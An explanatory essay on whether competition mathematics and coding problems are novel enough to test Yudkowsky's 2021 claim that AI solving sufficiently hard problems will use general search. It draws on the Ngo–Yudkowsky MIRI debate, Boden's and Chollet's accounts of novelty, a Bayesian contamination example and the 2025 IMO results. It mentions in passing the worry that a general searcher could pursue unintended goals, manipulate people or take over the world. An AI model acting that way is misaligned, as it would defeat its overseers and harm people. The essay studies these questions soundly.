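# Are competition mathematics and coding problems novel enough to test claims about general search?

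## What did the 2021 claim say about search and hard problems?

General search means finding actions, plans or proof steps that score well on some goal, using a method that works across many kinds of problem. A chess program searches only among chess moves, while a person who can plan a holiday, repair a spreadsheet and prove a theorem seems to have a more general method. People who worry about advanced AI care about general search because a system that can find good plans for almost any goal can also find plans for goals its makers never wanted.

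In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued to Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, that AI systems able to solve sufficiently hard problems will probably do so by general search. Language models have since reached gold-medal scores at mathematical olympiads and swept programming contests. Some people take those results as a sign that general search has arrived, others as a sign that AI can get very far without it. How strongly the results support either view depends on how new the problems were and on what Yudkowsky claimed. His claim was more hedged than the summaries of it that he kept correcting.

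### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes in text and guesses what comes next. Developers start with random parameters, feed the network text, and after each batch adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its guesses, a procedure called gradient descent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes training as an industrial process that runs simple update rules for millions of steps over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers don't write the resulting skills by hand, and they can't easily read them off the parameters, so people can disagree about how a model reached a correct answer.

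In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer may be the rules of a game, a program that checks answers, or a person. A reasoning model is a language model that, after reinforcement learning, writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The first to become widely known, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024, three years after Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation. The systems they could consider at the time included GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, and game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaZero.

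A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme, used to compare systems. Problems and solutions tend to leak onto the internet and from there into training data. This is why people care about a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing written is in its training data. A model cannot have memorised a problem composed after the cutoff, but its training data may well include an older problem that is nearly the same.

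### Inputs, results and scores

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked by text on Discord on 5 and 8 September, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. They discussed whether people could get world-saving work out of an AI without building something that might take over, and mathematics and search came up as part of this. It matters what Yudkowsky was replying to, because he later asked readers not to pick out any of his replies as his "main" argument, explaining that he says different things to people who are stuck on different points.

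Ngo began by hoping that AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people do while being far less "agentic", meaning far less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky answered that it would contradict his whole model of intelligence if certain problems turned out not to be search problems. He described search in deliberately simple terms. A result function f turns an input x into a result, and a scoring function s gives that result a score. Solving the problem means finding an x for which s(f(x)) is large.

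One of his examples was a cat catching a mouse. Here x is a pattern of signals to the cat's muscles, f(x) is where the cat and mouse end up, and s is high if the cat has the mouse. Proving a theorem fits the same form. In that case x is a sequence of proof steps, f(x) is what those steps establish, and s is high only if every step holds and the result is the theorem one wanted.

This description doesn't specify how the x is found, which Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed at length. Ngo asked whether it counts as search if he writes a poem by looking only a few words ahead and considering a couple of options at each point. Yudkowsky replied that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that for thinking about danger, the strength of the search matters more than the details of the process. Similarly, he said that much of what happens in the cat's brain may be pattern look-up, with no visible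 weighing of options. The look-ups all direct the cat towards the mouse because a history of catches and misses tuned them that way, so someone inspecting the cat neuron by neuron might not find a part that searches. He granted that the visual cortex on its own is plausibly not doing much searching, but added that every animal has more than a visual cortex.

He called all this consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing outputs for the results they lead to and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. He located it mainly in the work itself and gave much less weight to what kind of system does the work. In his view, a plan that reliably brings about some outcome is a path through time to that outcome, whether it was produced by a mind, a book of rules or a malfunctioning time machine.

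The claim could become empty if "search" is defined too broadly. If tuned look-ups can count as search, then looking inside a model and finding no tree of options doesn't refute Yudkowsky. And if success at a difficult task counts as search by definition, no olympiad result could bear on the question. Evidence can test only the part about generality, namely whether a system that solves hard problems does so with machinery that also works on quite different kinds of problems.

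### Why hard problems would favour one general method

On 8 September Ngo asked why, of all the minds that gradient descent might produce, strong general ones should be more common than other kinds that score just as well in training. Yudkowsky first replied that the answer depends on how hard one optimises, since gradient descent produces plenty of systems that are nothing like superintelligent. He then argued that some problems are hard because solving them means solving many subproblems. An easy way to handle all the subproblems is with patterns that overlap and fit together, so that whatever makes them fit on one subproblem carries over to the rest. He said many search methods will find such a set of patterns before they find a separate trick for each subproblem.

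Yudkowsky's argument involves two searches that are easily confused. Training searches through possible settings of the parameters, and the system it produces may itself search through possible plans or proofs. Yudkowsky argues that if the training problems are hard enough, the search through parameters tends to find a system that searches through plans. Suppose a task has two hundred subproblems. If each needed its own trick, training would have to find two hundred tricks separately by luck. But a rough method that helps a little with all of them earns reward on all of them from the start, and training can then improve it.

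He explained the spillover with an analogy: a system trained to drive red cars would also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that, because the two tasks have so much in common. One could in principle build a system that could drive only red cars, but that is not what one would get first.

The claim depends mostly on the word "first". Later on 8 September, Ngo tried to paraphrase Yudkowsky's view. He wrote that people will build AIs that do very difficult tasks by "searching over many options to find one that meets our criteria", and that such an AI "will need to be able to search in a very general and flexible way", which makes it hard to confine the search to one region. Yudkowsky objected to the words "will need to". "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space," he replied; the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) within reach of present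 technology is "liable to work in certain easier and simpler ways". Three days earlier, when Ngo's summary of the view on mathematics also sounded like a claim of necessity, Yudkowsky had said that much of his concern was about what happens first, not what could be done in principle.

The stronger wording still appears in the published log. Ngo wrote in his 10 September summary that anything able to solve hard problems of many kinds "must be doing a powerful search over possible solutions". Yudkowsky edited that sentence, changing "the core skill" to "a core skill", but left "must" alone. A few lines later he changed "so general" to "by default so general", and replaced "it'll be very hard to" constrain the search with "I don't currently see how to". The sentence with "must" could be quoted to attribute the strong version to Yudkowsky, but Ngo wrote it, and Yudkowsky added the hedges.

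Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the debate for the Alignment Newsletter, also read the claim in the weaker way. In his draft, which appears in the November exchange *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, he writes that plans able to change the world are consequentialist in the sense that "the simplest way to get them" is to forecast, look for obstacles and search for ways around them. He concludes that people will build systems that work this way first. Yudkowsky objected to several lines of the draft, including the phrase "his main argument", but not to this explanation.

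A claim about what training is likely to find first is a claim about odds, so testing it would take a series of cases. A single system couldn't refute it by solving a hard problem by shallow means, or establish it by plainly searching. In a follow-up conversation later that month in 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that there were only two major data points about general optimisation, natural selection and human beings. The human case does look impressive. Evolution shaped people for life on the savannah, and as a by-product they became able to build nuclear reactors and go to the Moon.

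Ngo offered an explanation of why humans generalise that does not carry over so easily to machines. A genome is too small to hold what the parents knew, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution therefore had to favour brains that are good at learning new things. He called this the genomic bottleneck. A neural network has no such bottleneck because it can store an enormous amount. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck was a valid reason why humans generalise, and he allowed that a system without it, one that relied on memorised patterns, would probably generalise from its own task to others more slowly. This weakens the evidence from humans.

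He also suspected that even large amounts of gradient descent on large transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors) would not produce such coherent, general patterns before some other design ended the world, though he added that he could be wrong. One of his reasons was that MuZero, a DeepMind game-player, plays better when run at a greater search depth, and GPT-3 could not be run that way. Reasoning models have since gained something similar, because letting them write longer chains of steps often improves their answers. If language models now solve hard problems by general search, he was right about the mechanism, but his guess about which machines would show it was wrong.

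### Where novelty comes in

The subproblem argument applies to old problems as well as new ones, since either can have many parts. Novelty came up when Ngo asked what separates a program that plays chess at human level from a system that could colonise the galaxy, given that machines already beat people at quite a few tasks with little or no general search. Yudkowsky had already agreed with that last point: "Indubitably and indeed, this is so." He said there was no simple answer, but that one aspect of the difference was domain generality, "which in turn is achieved through novel domain learning."

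He illustrated this with animals. Humans use equipment to breathe underwater and fly into space, though natural selection did not optimise them for either. Beavers build dams with specialised abilities and never go on to anything else. Iron claws would help many predators, but no species has evolved to find ore, burn charcoal and fire a furnace. He asked whether an AI could design nanotechnology as beavers build dams, with only specialised abilities and no general capacity to learn new fields, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." The passage is about entire new fields, with their own objects and rules, which are much more novel than a new question in a familiar subject.

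The nearest wording to "hard novel problems" comes from the follow-up conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, neither of whom used that phrase on 5 or 8 September. Ngo argued that if the theory behind consequentialism was as deep as Yudkowsky claimed, it should already have predicted something surprising that people could check. Yudkowsky predicted that if a large blob of network layers is trained until it "starts solving lots of novel problems", it will tend to weight outcomes by how much it wants them and possible futures by how likely they are, and by default it will roughly multiply the two to decide where limited resources go. This is the textbook rule of expected utility, which is to choose the plan with the highest total of probability times value. Ngo answered that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky replied that the theory predicts that people want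 some things more than others and act on what they think is likely, though these were not advance predictions. Ngo thought that any theory could make predictions of that kind.

Ngo had the stronger position if the goal is to test the prediction. The prediction concerns what goes on inside a system once it solves "lots of" novel problems, but it includes no list of problems and no measure of novelty. Yudkowsky explained that he could not supply a list because it is very hard to tell in advance which problems a given level of cognitive ability will solve. Even though Go is a fully specified game, he had not foreseen in 2014 that AI would master it in 2016.

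He named one task that he thought no one could get an AI to do without the world ending: build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. More generally, he set the bar at inventing an entire engineering discipline in a field where fully detailed simulation that takes little compute is not available. Formal mathematics is nearly the opposite case. A computer can check a machine-readable proof completely with little compute, so a prover can try and fail many times.

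MIRI's later publications emphasize novelty more than the 2021 claim did, which included the idea but didn't develop it in detail. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on the institute's site, has a section titled "Novelty and diversity of obstacles" in its chapter on why useful tasks like novel science are hard.

### What he conceded about mathematics

In the first session, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that his model ruled out very little, and that he would be extremely interested if an AI that only proved theorems could somehow save the world. Ngo then said he was imagining a system that trains by proving theorems which another system sets. His intuition was that such a system could go far beyond human level and still have no goals about the real world.

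Yudkowsky replied that people who do not know what proving theorems requires will be biased toward thinking it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Humans prove theorems with the same machinery that once dealt with stone handaxes and other humans, so a machine that learned to prove theorems might be closer than one would guess to dealing with handaxes and manipulating people.

After some discussion, Yudkowsky set out the part he agreed with. He imagined that a single theorem was only mildly out of human reach, and that a machine-readable proof of it would immediately save the world. His example was the ABC Conjecture, which says, roughly, that when two whole numbers have no common factor, their sum is only rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide either number or their sum. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012 that many number theorists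 do not accept, and Yudkowsky added the proviso "if you think it hasn't already been proven".

In that situation, he said, a plausible way to save the world would be to try to build a shallow mind that could prove the conjecture. It would rely on a great mass of relatively shallow patterns learned by self-play, without ever abstracting mathematics as deeply as humans do. By shallow patterns he meant memorised regularities that work near the training data but not away from it. The "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" might be enough. He was not sure the plan would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

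Twenty minutes later, Yudkowsky said that people pursue goals when they do mathematics, because they prove subtheorems on the way to theorems. A machine mathematician might work more like GPT-3 in its inscrutable parts, but it would still need an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework to supply the direction of search". In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, while a separate procedure written by the programmers looks ahead through possible lines of play. In a similar theorem prover, the network would suggest proof steps, and the outer program would try them and keep track of what was still unproved. Yudkowsky thought such a framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a mathematician "capable of superhuman formal theorem-proving but not agentic" would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He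 added that this could be wrong, but his model did not require it to be.

This concedes a lot, because it allows that a machine without general search could get superhuman results in a field most people regard as one of the highest forms of human thought. The machine would still do plenty of search, but people would have built that search by hand, and it would work only on formal proofs. It's unclear whether this rules out mathematics as a test altogether, since other things he said over the two days count against that.

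Some of these are limits on the concession itself. It covers only formal proofs that nobody needs to have explained. Ngo immediately said that this was not the machine he had in mind. He had imagined a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do, and perhaps understood only mathematics. Yudkowsky's prover also learns from playing against itself at proofs, whereas a language model learns from everything people write down. He said that predicting text about deep, goal-directed reasoning is an attempt to get fully general abilities by another path, and he saw no gain in safety from it. The models that now win olympiad medals are much more like language models of this kind than like the prover he was prepared to allow.

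He was also unsure that mathematics could be separated from other kinds of thought. Science requires an AI to form hypotheses about the real world and often to design experiments that distinguish between them, which is already a form of planning. Although theorem-proving seems to require none of this, he remarked that inferring hidden causes from observations is also part of how humans do mathematics and is "possibly inextricable from math in general". If so, an AI that learned mathematics might also learn to do science. Near the end of the second session, he used arithmetic as an example when Ngo asked what it means for the parts of someone's thinking to work well together. A long chain of correct reasoning about numbers can branch and rejoin and still end in a true statement about numbers, rather than something about tribal politics. This was what he meant by coherence, and he expected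 hard training to produce it.

### Ngo's view, and a test for shallow patterns

Ngo held that mathematics is "much more about pattern recognition than, say, being a CEO". He thought proving a theorem takes much less coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and ability to monitor one's own thinking than running a company does. He argued more broadly that a system acquires the traits its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for surviving and outcompeting each other, and hardly at all for doing science, so an AI that matches Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one that matches him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky accepted that this was literally true "in a certain broad sense", but said Ngo would overestimate how far it applies until he knew what the two abilities have in common.

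Ngo argued that the bias could also run the other way, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind different human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed again, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the visual and auditory cortex, would assume that anything able to see must also be able to hear. Both had now granted that ignorance could be misleading either side, and nothing they knew about brains or neural networks in 2021 could settle which side it was.

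Shah's view fell between theirs. He expected the heuristics inside AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to the planning that Yudkowsky called consequentialist, and he read Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper change of kind. Soares did expect such a change. In his notes on the September sessions, he admitted that memorising shallow patterns had already gone further than he thought it would, but he still predicted that it would not be enough. Yudkowsky told Ngo that one of the more plausible miracles he could name in advance was that zillions of shallow patterns might "overlap and recombine into larger cognitive structures" and add up to a brilliant engineer of nanosystems that never learned anything more general. In a later conversation with Ngo about GPT-3, he called its shallow pattern-memorisation some evidence for a rival view, which he associated with Dario Amodei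 and, less directly, with Paul Christiano.

In their conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky together arrived at a test for telling shallow understanding from deep. Ngo had suggested that an AI might have a shallow understanding of how to cause things in the world. When Yudkowsky asked what he meant by "shallow", Ngo said he meant it in the same sense that Yudkowsky had called GPT-3's grasp of language shallow. Yudkowsky explained that such a system has memorised many patterns from a large dataset, and that one can verify this by giving it "an example mildly outside the dataset" and watching it fail. Ngo said that was roughly what he meant.

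Yudkowsky then gave an example of the test but acknowledged evidence against it. He would have liked to say that nobody should be surprised if GPT-4, which did not yet exist, learned to calculate 27 × 18 but could not give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. However, Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, had just shown that the two abilities are very closely related. A problem that seems to a person to go beyond the training data may not do so for a network trained on millions of sums and rectangles.

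Failing the test is also more informative than passing it. A system that fails on a slightly altered problem was relying on memorised patterns, at least for that problem, while success shows only that the system's patterns, whatever they are, extend that far. Ngo and Yudkowsky also had no agreed measure of "mildly". A few minutes after the rectangle example, Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo found this tenfold increase unsurprising. Yudkowsky said that, having seen one factor of ten, he would not be surprised by two factors of ten.

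## What makes a problem novel, and why does it matter for the test?

Ngo and Yudkowsky's test for shallow patterns requires measuring how far a problem is from the training data. This distance is hard to measure because a problem can be new in at least three ways, and some of them don't make the problem harder to solve.

Statement novelty means only that the problem as worded has not appeared before. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, includes a simple example. A model practises counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and then has to count them in a regular twelve-sided figure, which is a new question that can be solved by the same method.

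A problem has method novelty if its solution needs a step or idea outside the known techniques. For example, by 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves all equations of the fifth degree. Some of these equations can be solved that way, but nobody knew what distinguished them from the rest. Évariste Galois answered this by associating each equation with a group of permutations of its solutions, a kind of object that mathematicians had not used for this before.

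Domain novelty means the solver must learn the rules or concepts of a field its training did not cover. A chess program would face it if it had to work out the legal moves of an unfamiliar board game only by watching people play.

A problem can have any of these kinds of novelty without the others. A conjecture that has stood in textbooks for fifty years has no statement novelty, since it appears many times in every large language model's training data, but its proof may need a great deal of method novelty. The first exercise in a new subject may be trivial for anyone who has learned the rules. Statement novelty alone is easy to achieve. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) makes this point about Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It argues that if "new" means "absent from Mathlib", then trivial theorems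 that an automatic tool can prove without any real idea count as new, and so do results that mathematicians published long ago in ordinary prose.

It also matters who the problem is new to. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. P-creativity is enough for finding out how a solver works. A child who discovers, without help, the quick way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 has done some real searching, even though the trick is centuries old. Language models are trained on so much text that few published tricks are new to them, so testing one on an unfamiliar method usually requires a method that nobody has published.

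### Boden's kinds of creativity

Boden also divides creativity by how the new idea comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity follows the rules of an accepted style or theory to find out what is possible within it. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to give up the assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring. Boden's earlier *Precis of The creative mind* (1994) called new combinations "improbabilist" and the deeper kind of creativity "impossibilist", because the old space of ideas could not have generated its results.

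These types correspond fairly directly to kinds of search. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) presents a framework for making language models reason more creatively. In it, combinational reasoning changes where the solver gets the parts of a solution, exploratory reasoning changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules, and transformational reasoning changes the rules for what counts as a solution. A problem with only statement novelty usually needs only exploration. Method novelty can come from an unlikely combination or a changed rule.

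Sun and colleagues built an experiment around the three types. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a thousand problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from those in a known way. The exploratory test used harder problems of the same kind. The compositional test, their version of Boden's combinational type, required two skills that the model had been trained on only separately. For instance, the model might be trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, to factorise polynomials, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

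In the transformative test, the tactic the model had practised no longer worked. One training problem was a cubic equation, which the model could solve by listing the possible fractions and trying each. The test problem was x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, none of whose solutions is a fraction. The substitution x = t − 2/t makes most of the terms cancel and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵.

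The results differed a lot between the three. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model had scored 30%, training added 61 points at the practised difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. The model mostly failed problems that needed two skills together, even if it had learned both, and its accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings.

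The model was small even by the standards of 2025, so its failures are weak evidence about the systems that now win medals. The experiment does show that a system can handle one kind of novelty and fail at another. Another limitation is that Sun and colleagues chose the thousand practice problems but not the text the model first learned from, which may well have included the substitution trick. On matrix-rank problems, the model did unusually well on the "transformative" version before any practice, and practice made it worse.

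### Chollet's definition

Boden's types mostly describe what people do with a field they already know. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, was more concerned with learning new ones. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (what it has before it starts learning), its experience (what it learns from) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. If two programs play chess equally well, the more intelligent one by this definition needed fewer games and less built-in chess knowledge to reach that level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on Chollet's puzzles, bases its definition of AGI on this and warns that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, which hides how well a system generalises.

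Chollet defines generalisation difficulty by the length of computer programs. Suppose one has the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training problems, and needs the shortest program that does well enough at a new task. The generalisation difficulty is roughly the fraction of the new program that one would still have to write. It is close to 0 if the old program already does the job and close to 1 if the old program is no help. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so the definition is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measurement. It implies that a problem's novelty depends on the solver's training. The same geometry problem could have a difficulty close to 0 for a system that has practised on ten thousand similar ones and much higher for a system that has seen none.

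Learning efficiently is different from searching generally, however. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. A language model that needed trillions of words of text may be a very inefficient learner and still, once trained, search for plans or proofs by a general method. The 2021 claim is about the trained system, so a low efficiency score would not show that general search is absent. The relevant part of Chollet's definition is therefore generalisation difficulty.

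### What a success can show

Suppose a system wins a contest in which every problem can be solved with techniques from its training data. Those techniques would have been enough to win, so the win doesn't show that general search has arrived, though someone who believes the 2021 claim may say it does.

A text predictor's success on hard problems does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that *sufficiently* hard problems require general search. What people find difficult is a poor guide to which problems are sufficiently hard. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers without general search, and nobody counts this against him. A counterexample would be a system that solves problems beyond its stored techniques, and does so without general search.

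An example with invented numbers shows how much a problem's novelty matters. Let G be the hypothesis that the system searches generally and R the hypothesis that it recombines stored patterns. Assume that exactly one is true and that they start out equally likely. Suppose the system would win a certain contest with probability 0.9 under G and 0.7 under R. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, which raises the probability of G from 50% to 56%. Now suppose the system would solve a problem far from known methods with probability 0.5 under G and 0.05 under R. The ratio is 10, so a success would raise the probability of G from 50% to 91%, even though a general searcher would fail half the time.

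Suppose there is a 30% chance that the solution to this second problem was in the training data, and that if it was, the system would have reproduced it under either hypothesis. Each probability p becomes 0.3 + 0.7p. The ratio falls from 10 to 1.9, and the probability of G after a success falls to 66%.

| Invented case | Chance of success under G | Chance of success under R | Likelihood ratio | G after a success | G after a failure |
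|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 56% | 25% |
| Problem far from known methods | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% | 34% |
| The same problem, with a 30% chance of a leak | 0.65 | 0.335 | 1.9 | 66% | 34% |

The ratio falls fastest when the chance of contamination is small. With these numbers, a 6% chance that the solution was in the training data is enough to cut the ratio from 10 to 5. With a 30% chance, no problem could give a ratio above about 3.3, because a system that only recombines would succeed at least 30% of the time. The contamination rates that researchers measure in real benchmarks therefore matter a great deal.

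Losing the contest would be stronger evidence against G than failing at the far problem, because a general searcher should seldom fail at something it finds that easy. The leak doesn't change how much a failure counts against G, since a system that failed evidently did not have the answer stored.

After the first few contest wins, more wins add little evidence because they are not independent. If they were, ten wins at 1.29 each would multiply to a ratio of about 12, which is better than one success on the far problem. But if stored techniques solve this year's problems, they will probably solve next year's too, and a system that only recombines them would win both years for the same reason.

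The result depends most on the 0.05 chance that recombination alone would solve the far problem. Someone with more faith in recombination might put that chance at 0.3, and a success would then raise the probability of G to only about 63%, not much higher than success in the contest would. So much of the dispute is about which problems recombination alone can solve.

### Is all mathematics recombination?

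Mathematicians have often described their own work as recombination. Jacques Hadamard collected accounts from famous mathematicians, scientists and composers of how their ideas came to them, and *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) traces the combinatorial view of invention back to him. Henri Poincaré had put the idea more carefully, in a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*. He wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical entities, but that there would be infinitely many and most would be of no interest. He described invention as "discernment, choice" because creating means making the small minority of combinations that are useful.

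One objection is that if every theorem comes from choosing among combinations of known things, then R is true of Gauss, and requiring novelty would exclude every result anyone has ever proved.

One can argue that not all mathematics is a search among candidates of a known kind. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, points to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which turned the work of a human clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object, the Turing machine. Turing had no list of possible formalisations of computing to pick from. He first had to see that computing could be formalised. By contrast, the AI systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve propose and score candidates for a problem that already specifies what kind of object a candidate is. Gangloff argues that if today's systems only recombine existing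 material, they cannot in principle produce new kinds of object, however long they run.

Gangloff admits that the "if" is a conjecture based on the pattern of results so far. Some developers report the same pattern. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which covers AI agents that design algorithms, describes the best results as sophisticated adaptations of known techniques and reports that genuinely new concepts remained difficult.

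Requiring a new kind of object would make the test much too strict, though, because almost every working mathematician would fail if they had to invent something like the Turing machine. Boden thinks that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

The distinction between exploring a space and transforming it is also less clear than Gangloff needs it to be. Boden says there is no clear-cut line, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. She mentions, but doesn't accept, the view that transformation is just exploration among the rules themselves. Turing's definition can be written in symbols that existed in 1935, so at the level of symbols it too is a combination of old parts, though one of an unimaginable number of possible combinations.

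A better reply to the objection is that novelty has degrees. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, grades the main ideas in 38 groups of AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. The grades are "new", "new combination", "incremental" and "unclear", and an idea can count as new even if all its parts are classical. Several ideas received intermediate grades, such as "combination bordering new". One manuscript applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about groups, and Xie's survey found no precedent for this use. The grades are rough because an AI did the initial reading, the searches for earlier work were incomplete, and nobody had refereed the proofs.

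Novelty can also decrease over time. *Proof Perplexity* (2026), a proposal for measuring how far machine proofs go beyond the literature, describes earlier work by Somani that compares a proof's route with past versions of Mathlib. A route that was rare when first used gets a lower novelty score once similar routes become common.

### Counting the combinations

Two proofs can both recombine known techniques and still need very different amounts of search. Suppose a solver knows 20 techniques and a proof takes 3 steps, each using one technique. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible sequences, and a computer that tries a thousand a second will try them all in eight seconds. If the proof takes 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ sequences, about 10 trillion, and the same computer will need more than three hundred years.

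The number of possible sequences depends on how many techniques there are to choose from, as well as on the number of steps. With 1,000 techniques, even 3 steps give a billion sequences. This is why combining ideas from distant fields can be a bigger achievement than writing a longer proof that stays within one field.

*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a possible example. The question was how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more such pairs than the conjectured limit. The connection between the two fields wasn't entirely new, because Paul Erdős had used number theory on the same question in 1946. Still, a solver who had to look beyond geometry had many more possible methods to consider.

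These counts assume that the solver tries sequences blindly and finds out only at the end whether one works. Good judgement reduces them. If the solver can rule out 18 of the 20 techniques at each step, a 10-step proof leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If it can check each step before going on to the next, it needs at most 10 × 20 = 200 attempts.

In a passage quoted in Brain Pickings' *French Polymath Henri Poincaré on How the Inventor’s Mind Works, 1908* (2012), Poincaré says that a lifetime would be too short to examine all the combinations, and that the sterile ones never even come before the inventor's mind. Boden saw the same difficulty in computers, writing that a program can make new combinations "until kingdom come" and that the problem is to prune them. In 2009 she concluded that combinational creativity was the hardest of her three types for AI because programs lacked the rich store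 of associations that any adult has, though language models have since acquired something like it.

A long proof may therefore come from a lot of search, or from stored patterns so good that little search is needed. The second explanation gets weaker the further a problem is from known methods. The patterns that narrow the search come from solved problems, so there is less reason to trust them on problems of a different kind. Without them, the solver has to try far more combinations or judge which are promising by a method that still works on unfamiliar problems.

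A program can do a huge amount of search without that search being general, as with chess programs or the shallow theorem-prover that Yudkowsky thought might be possible. Method novelty in a single field can show that a solver went beyond its stored techniques, but only testing it in another field can show whether it would search as well there, preferably a field its training did not cover.

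## How new are olympiad problems, and do known techniques solve them?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils from more than a hundred countries, and its rules guard against repeated problems. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), every participating country except the host should propose up to six problems with solutions. The proposals must be new and never used or suggested for another competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of the countries' team leaders chooses the six contest problems from it. A leader must tell the jury if they, their team or anyone who helped prepare the team already knows a shortlisted problem.

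These rules secure statement novelty about as well as any exam could. A model whose training cutoff falls before the contest cannot have read the problems. But the jury can reject only problems its members recognise, and a language model has read far more than they have. Greg Burnham made this point in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), a set of forecasts from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Olympiad problem writers sometimes take their ideas from research, so a niche journal article may contain the trick. At the 2025 national olympiad of the United States (USAMO), models recognised that one problem was related to Gabriel graphs, a way of joining points in the plane that few contestants would have met, but this wasn't enough for them to solve it.

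The rules also favour known methods. Proposals should come from pre-university mathematics, and contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, with only writing and drawing instruments. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a former member of the South Korean team argued that this limits how hard the problems can be, since the intended solution is no longer than a page. Contestants also know that a solution exists, whereas a researcher may be trying to prove a false statement. Another commenter thought this difference mattered little for a machine, which can try to prove and disprove a statement in parallel.

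People in the same thread disagreed about how closely new problems resemble old ones. One guessed that someone who had read every published olympiad problem would need little creativity for at least a couple of the problems on a new paper. Another had overheard contestants say that this already happens to them, but suspected that such problems still take a lot of reasoning even after the contestant notices the resemblance. Somebody suggested a competition to find the closest existing relatives of each new problem, and its results would have been a better basis for the discussion than these guesses.

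The jury also judges difficulty by what pupils can do. In the comments under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another elite contest, wrote that the IMO jury doesn't mind if brute calculation can solve a problem, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours. A computer may finish the same calculation in seconds. Another commenter noted that any program that can rewrite an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative, can prove Problem 3 of the 2005 IMO in one line.

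### The scores of 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI itself arranged for three former IMO medallists to grade each proof independently, and they had to agree on the score.

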